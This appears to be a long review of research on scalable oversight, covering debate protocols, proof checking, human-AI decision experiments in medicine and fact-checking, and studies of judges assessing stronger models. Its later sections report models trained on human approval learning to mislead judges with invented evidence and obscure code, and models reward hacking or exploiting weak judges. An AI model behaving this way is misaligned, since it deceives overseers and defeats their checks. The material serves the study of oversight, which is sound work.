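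An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being overturned. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that it works because most studies say so. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make it certain that the conclusion is overturned. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, which protects the judge but may discard true answers.

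Both versions of debate still need a model that argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues showed that a verifier can sometimes work with a single untrusted prover if the result is robust, meaning that it would not change if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same if 5% of them were wrong. To defend a false conclusion, the prover must misreport more than 5% of the judgements, so a random sample of 60 would include at least one false report about 95% of the time. No efficient method works for every task, because some results depend on every judgement being right.

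The verifier also has to stop the prover from changing its reports to suit the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by restoring the prover to a saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on what the verifier has already asked. In a test that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

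### When the verifier makes mistakes

In these protocols, an algorithm carries out the checks without error, whereas a person may misread a record or lose concentration. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for such mistakes when a person questions a large language model (LLM) about one of its claims.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each round has at least a 1/J chance of picking a requirement it violates. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim goes undetected in a round with probability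 at most 1 − c/J.

The organiser rejects the schedule after any failed check. Each passed check multiplies a running measure of evidence by 1/(1 − c/J), and the organiser accepts the schedule when the measure reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM answers. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the chance that the LLM answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. More rounds therefore protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail.

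With 100 requirements, 90% reliable checking and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is practically zero. At 99.9% reliability, the number of checks falls to 299 and the guaranteed chance rises to about 74%, if the LLM always answers adequately. In both cases, going through the list of requirements once would be a better use of the organiser's time.

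Random questions are more useful when each is likely to expose an error. A simple randomised test catches a wrong product of two matrices (grids of numbers) at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, five such tests limited the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort. Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably people carry out either procedure.

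They also ran simulations in which one LLM questioned another without prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong answers from the larger Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones. On harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. Questioning a stronger model did not help when the weaker one couldn't tell good support for an answer from bad.

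### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, software can check proofs. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Its core, a fairly small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A person who trusts the kernel and the axioms can accept a proof that passes without understanding it or trusting its author.

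Mathematicians can miss errors without such help. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the mistake.

However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement it writes requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement. The statement also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a person who understands sorting has to notice the omission.

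Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to verify one of their theorems about doubly-efficient debate, but the protocol in the Lean version differs from the printed one in a few details, including its source of randomness. The gap between what is checked and what people want to know can be much wider, so people still have to judge whether a correct result matters. On a public website, AI agents have been working on P versus NP since 22 November 2026, and every claim must pass Lean before it counts. Maier reports that after about twenty hours they had 457 checked lemmas (intermediate results), and that none of this showed an answer was any closer. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) likewise points out that each check establishes something precise, which can be very far from the original question.

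### Three kinds of task

Some tasks can be checked mechanically, such as factoring a number, proving a formal statement, or breaking a cryptographic scheme when a computer can run the attack, as it could with HAWK. On these tasks, a person can oversee a system of almost any ability, provided the check covers what the person wants. Software tests often don't cover all of it, because they include only the cases somebody thought of.

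For other tasks, people can find out whether the work was good by waiting or running an experiment. A doctor who can't follow how a model designed a drug can still read the results of a clinical trial, and a farmer can compare rain forecasts with the weather. But the evidence may be expensive or arrive after the harm is done. It may also require many cases, since one dry day doesn't refute a forecast that gave a 70% chance of rain.

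Business strategy and long-range policy often have neither kind of check. If a government adopts a thirty-year energy plan, many other things will affect the outcome, and nobody will see what would have happened under a different plan. People may also disagree about what counts as success. An overseer can still verify parts of the plan, such as its arithmetic or its claims about existing power stations, without being able to judge the whole.

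Debate would be most valuable for tasks like these, but its guarantees are weakest there. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their theorems because people don't agree on what would make such claims true. Prover-estimator debate might suit a policy supported by many independent pieces of evidence, but a plan that needs twenty predictions to all come true fails if one is wrong, just as a long proof fails if one step is wrong. The protocol also needs an honest model that can correctly judge each of its subclaims, and there may be no model that can predict the price of electricity in thirty years.

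## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

The guarantees for debate assume that a person answers at least the last small question correctly. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly studied a simpler setup, in which an AI system suggests an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Their experiments measure how often the person's decision improves on the suggestion.

### The results of 106 experiments

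*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Many experiments tested several kinds of help or used several measures, so the analysis covers 370 results (effect sizes).

The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy, size of error or quality of work. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted each result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how far individual scores lie from the average), with a correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a tool that raises the average by 5 points has a g of 0.5. By convention,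 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). If only the measured score mattered, an organisation would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports tests of how robust these averages are. People working with AI still did significantly worse than the better of people or AI alone when any single experiment was left out. The gain over people alone is less certain, because the pattern of results suggests that favourable findings were more likely to be published.

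The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). If this pattern holds as AI improves, human involvement will lower the score on more tasks. But tasks were not assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways.

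In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone on one task, but more accurate than either people or the AI alone on another. The tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews and sorting photographs of birds into ten classes. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

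The two tasks offered similar room for improvement. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, either the person or the AI would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, 14 or 15 points above the better of the two working alone. People with AI advice scored 9 points above the better of the two on the birds, but 4 points below it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for that decision when they disagree with the AI.

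Part of the loss may come from how researchers arranged the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average g of 0.22 is too uncertain to support a conclusion (−0.42 to 0.87). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, had an average g of 0.19, compared with −0.27 for choices among fixed options. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the average for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero.

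### Whether people had a chance to learn

Explaining the AI's output to people, or telling them how confident the AI was, made no significant difference in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that most participants had no chance to learn how to use such information. In the typical study, a participant judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included *outcome feedback*, in which participants learn the correct answer after each case.

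Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback. A positive g in the table means that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone.

| Studies | Number of results | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
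| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The estimated benefit of feedback across all the studies is 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among studies with explanations it is 0.60, but the interval is 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the studies that provided it may have had better results for another reason. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

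Hullman and colleagues argue that some of these studies gave participants too little information to identify the right answer. Even a perfectly rational person would have failed at those tasks, so we can't learn much about human weakness from those studies.

Feedback is not available for tasks such as long-range policy, where nobody learns the right answer in time. What people learn from feedback also matters. Using records of individual decisions from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them when they had informative signals to learn from. Deferring to a better system reduces false overrides, but it doesn't make anyone better at catching the system's errors.

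### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A nurse makes the first kind by following a screen's recommendation to give a dose that looks wrong, and the second by overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared.

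The bias affects experts at tasks they do for a living. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the shares were 79.7% and 19.8%. The lower figure in each pair is the radiologists' detection rate for wrong suggestions.

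In these experiments the system makes occasional mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when a good system breaks down. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its advice so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

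Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which is meant to make people think for themselves before a machine influences them.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block but better in the other three, so they were overruling some of its mistakes. Even in those three blocks, though, they were less accurate than the cognitive-forcing group had been before seeing any advice, and that group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: doing better than the AI alone, or doing no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard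 in the first block, when the AI was reliable, and the second in the later blocks, when it was not.

Cognitive forcing, which made participants classify the sound before seeing the advice, didn't improve accuracy. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The last ten suggestions were all wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% on them by choosing the opposite.

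Real oversight could be better or worse than this. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, and none of them could examine a patient or order another test. In the last block, the sound also didn't match its picture on the screen, so the researchers can't say which problem caused the low scores. It is also hard to tell a 60% reliable system from a 90% reliable one in ten cases, especially for someone unsure of their own answers. A hospital that compared thousands of outputs with later diagnoses would be much more likely to notice the difference, and Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this kind of monitoring.

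### Physicians working with language models

Results from simpler classifiers may not carry over to language models, which can give a physician reasons and alternatives as well as an answer. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic scores, although the model alone scored much higher than the physicians.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve on that result by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticise both. Seventy US physicians used it on up to six written cases.

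*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Three-quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestions and could revise their answers.

| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
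|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the physician did | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials graded physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, while the third counted how often the right diagnosis was among a participant's top three. The model alone scored highest in each trial, though its lead over the physicians who used it in the second may have been due to chance. So better ways of working together can produce large gains over physicians alone, but none of these trials found synergy.

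In the kidney trial, physicians missed much of the possible gain by not taking correct advice. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, but physicians corrected only 85 of those answers. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The radiologists and the heart-sound participants accepted advice they should have rejected, whereas these physicians mostly made the opposite mistake. Telling everyone to be more sceptical of AI might have helped the first two groups but would probably have made the third less accurate.

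Training may help physicians recognise good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians first took a course in AI literacy. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. But MedPage Today (2026) reports a randomised trial in which even a language model that European regulators had cleared for medical diagnosis did not make physicians more accurate on rheumatology cases, though it reduced the time they needed.

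Everett and colleagues also tested whether the order of opinions matters. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall, but this could be due to chance, and the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The model-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine what happens to a patient. These findings and the heart-sound results give little support to the idea that people use AI advice better if they commit to an answer first.

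The order affected the model too. It was instructed to analyze each case independently, but its analysis tended to resemble the physician's answers when it received them with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A model's agreement with a physician is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears if the model was given the physician's answers first.

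Doctors and models can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they couldn't.

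When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that seeing the suggestion misled anyone. The assistant's influence can't explain the 38.8%, because those physicians never saw its suggestion. The case may have pointed both towards the same error, or they may have shared the error because the assistant heard only the answers to questions the physician chose to ask. Either way, a physician would be a poor check on those errors. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

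### Giving people only the doubtful cases

In most of these experiments, a person decided every case, including those on which the AI was almost certainly right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested, at Google DeepMind, letting the AI decide when it was confident and people decide when it was not. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the most common one.

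The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and majority votes among several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This combination achieved human-AI synergy even though the AI was the better rater overall, a situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses on average.

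Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the AI's work would make people more accurate on the doubtful sentences, comparing nine groups shown different parts with a group that had no help. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked better. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, accuracy didn't fall. In a further round, majority votes based on this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

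The gain is limited because people judged only 15% of the sentences. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were on sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI was confident about them. To catch those errors, an organisation would need some sign other than the AI's confidence that an error was likely. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the benefit might be slightly smaller on new ones. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

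The best form of help changed as people gained experience. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate, and individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, still better than either alone. But the quotations no longer improved their judgement of doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. The experiment did not test what happens when the AI improves rather than the raters. People might then outperform it on fewer sentences, or its confidence might better indicate which sentences they should judge.

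### Limits of laboratory tasks

An experimenter has to know the right answer to score a participant. Careful human raters supplied the answers for the DeepMind experiment, and experienced physicians graded the responses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. So someone could judge every task in these experiments, even where the participants did badly. The same kind of experiment would be impossible if no expert, program or later event could establish whether an AI system's work was right, because the experimenter would also miss any error that participants missed.

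These experiments can show how people behave when a machine offers them an answer to a task they are able to judge. Experienced radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions about mammograms that they would normally have rated correctly. The ability to judge a task is therefore not enough for reliable oversight, and there is little reason to expect people to do better without it.

Laboratory conditions may also make oversight look worse than it is. A participant usually works alone for an hour or so with nothing at stake, whereas an engineer at work can run the code or ask a colleague. Physicians in ordinary practice may be less inclined to copy from AI than those in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from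 notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

These experiments also provide almost no evidence about how well people catch rare but very serious errors, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as a reason to keep people involved. A participant who judges 30 cases will probably never see an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

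A much stronger system could also make different kinds of errors. Schlicker and colleagues wrote their AI's mistakes by hand, and none of the systems in these trials was trying to deceive its user. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process.

Researchers can simulate a large gap in ability between the judges and the AI by sandwiching or by hiding information from the judges. Sandwiching assumes that laypeople misjudge today's models in ways similar to how experts would misjudge far stronger ones.

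## Experiments in which judges assess stronger models

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge who doesn't, so they have to create the judge's disadvantage artificially. Each method leaves the judge ignorant in a slightly different way.

### How researchers create the gap

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts who know the answers check the results. In an early test, Bowman and colleagues had laypeople chat with an unreliable language model about difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it.

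*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this gain. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. A participant could have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models learn more.

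Researchers can also hide a text from the judge. The model reads a long story and argues about what happens in it, while the judge sees only the arguments and a few short quotations. The judge lacks information that reading the story would provide, whereas someone who can't follow a proof wouldn't be helped by reading all of it. Results from these experiments therefore apply more directly to a contract that nobody has time to read than to mathematics that the overseer can't understand.

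A cheaper method replaces the person with a weaker language model. Researchers can then collect tens of thousands of judgements, but they have to assume that a weak model errs in roughly the way a person would.

### Models that learn to mislead their judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval teaches it to seem right when it is wrong. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each.

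A model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, one based on people's ratings of arguments on this kind of task and the other on the general preferences of users who compare chatbots online. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They could see the passage but didn't have time to read it closely.

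The other model wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because they had noticed that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for its problem, 34 on average.

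Training the model led people to approve more of its outputs in all three cases but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
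| Questions, ratings from this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on ratings from the same task, the readers did worse than chance. The students recognised about 70% of the wrong programs before the model's training but only 52% afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on each program.

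The judges' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but afterward its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

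Most of these judges lacked time rather than ability. The right answers to the questions came from readers who had not been rushed, so the experiment doesn't show that training would fool someone who read the whole passage. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, although it matched the students' judgements almost as closely as those judgements matched one another. But companies also collect ratings from people in a hurry, and a developer who spot-checks a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

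When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This reward can be used only where someone can establish the right answer for every training example.

### Critiques and debates about hidden texts

Judges may do better with help from another model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes models trained at OpenAI to write critiques of code. A reviewer who might miss a bug then has a written critique to examine. Wen and colleagues noted at the time that few tests of such help used subtle errors that mislead people. A critique can also be wrong, and a reviewer who can't assess the code may be unable to assess the critique.

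Debate lets a second model answer the objection, and experiments can test its central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories that were hidden from them. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations that software had verified. Most debaters were students on New York University's debating team, standing in for future AI systems that would argue well. The researchers also ran debates between two copies of GPT-4.

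Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an answer assigned at random and is therefore wrong half the time. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story and question, with language models as the debaters. They tested both people and language models as judges, and measured how well the judges did without help.

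| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate made no detectable difference with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was a poor liar and an opponent who exposes lies is of little use when the judge can already spot them. Judges who consulted GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

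Khan and colleagues then made their models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for debate, because it suggests the method could improve with the models. But the questions were about stories that contained the answers, and judges could trust the verified quotations, which couldn't settle a question such as what next year's unemployment rate will be.

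The human debates could also have been better. In 46% of those that ended in a wrong judgement, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

### Debate without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for.

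Judges did not do consistently better with debate than when answering alone, except where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Debate therefore helped least reliably when the debaters' only advantage was their ability, which is closer to the situation of a person supervising a much stronger system.

Random assignment also makes consultancy look worse than most advice from a deployed model, which usually gives the answer it rates most likely and is usually right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that when Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer (*open consultancy*), debate had no consistent advantage. Judges were more accurate with debate when the model's own answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right, so debate raised the detection rate but caused more false overrides.

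### Comparing judges with simple trust in the model

An organisation with a fairly accurate model needs to know whether using a judge improves on accepting all the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues tested this with people in two studies, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people know.

In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions with two options, then discussed them with an OpenAI model and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%.

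Participants corrected the model in 72 of the 192 cases in which it was wrong (37.5%). But their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

Participants contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model had earlier chosen the wrong answer but argued for the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, combined pieces of information, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently.

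Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. The difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant, but those who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong.

In the second study, 106 paid freelancers had much more time. Each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answers. Those with the questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%.

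Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and were also right 73% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to GPT-4's, either they or the model would have been right about 93% of the time. The freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer got almost none of this possible gain. After their research, they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. They may have taken each fact that agreed with part of the answer as support for the whole.

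Offering some of the freelancers $15 for every right answer didn't remove this effect. However, the comparison group was very small. Experts also thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions would be useful, so better advice might have helped more.

As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any method had helped human judges do better than they did using open consultancy with a leading model. Later that year, *Human-AI Complementarity* reported that combining human and AI judgments beat the AI alone, but it achieved this by giving people only the doubtful cases.

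### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People who judge a model's claims about medicine or politics often already have an opinion, unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among people who read a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who had a consultant. Consultants most reduced the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs, which fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with them.

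In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. They divided 507 people into groups that used different methods and asked them about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of each group began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The two debaters then argued about a more specific claim on the same topic.

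Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, a statistically significant gain, while those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But 57.6% is still low for a question with two possible answers, where guessing would average 50%. Another group, tested on a related claim after the debate, scored 58.4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

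Without any debate, GPT-5.2 answered these questions correctly 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%, compared with 57.6% for people after a debate. People would have been right more often if they had believed either model's honest answers, but debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether a model's answers can be trusted.

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Among those in the debate and discussion groups who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

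Debate had mixed effects on the model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Weak models can't replace people as judges in these tests, because the same debates can help one and harm the other.

### Debate as a training method

Debate can also supply the reward during training, where Wen and colleagues found that weak judgement does harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge gives a stronger model better training signals after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer, and reports a benefit from debate.

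*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines training in which a model, rather than a person, judges the outputs. *Reward hacking* means learning to earn a high reward without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues describe their work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method.

One of its experiments weakened the judge so that it had to rely more on the debaters. The judge saw an answer alone, an answer and an opponent's reply, or both followed by a rebuttal. Each extra turn kept the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and made the trained model more accurate. A model trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

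These results support debate where the trained model can be measured against a known answer. They don't show that models stop learning to exploit their judge. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit that judge.

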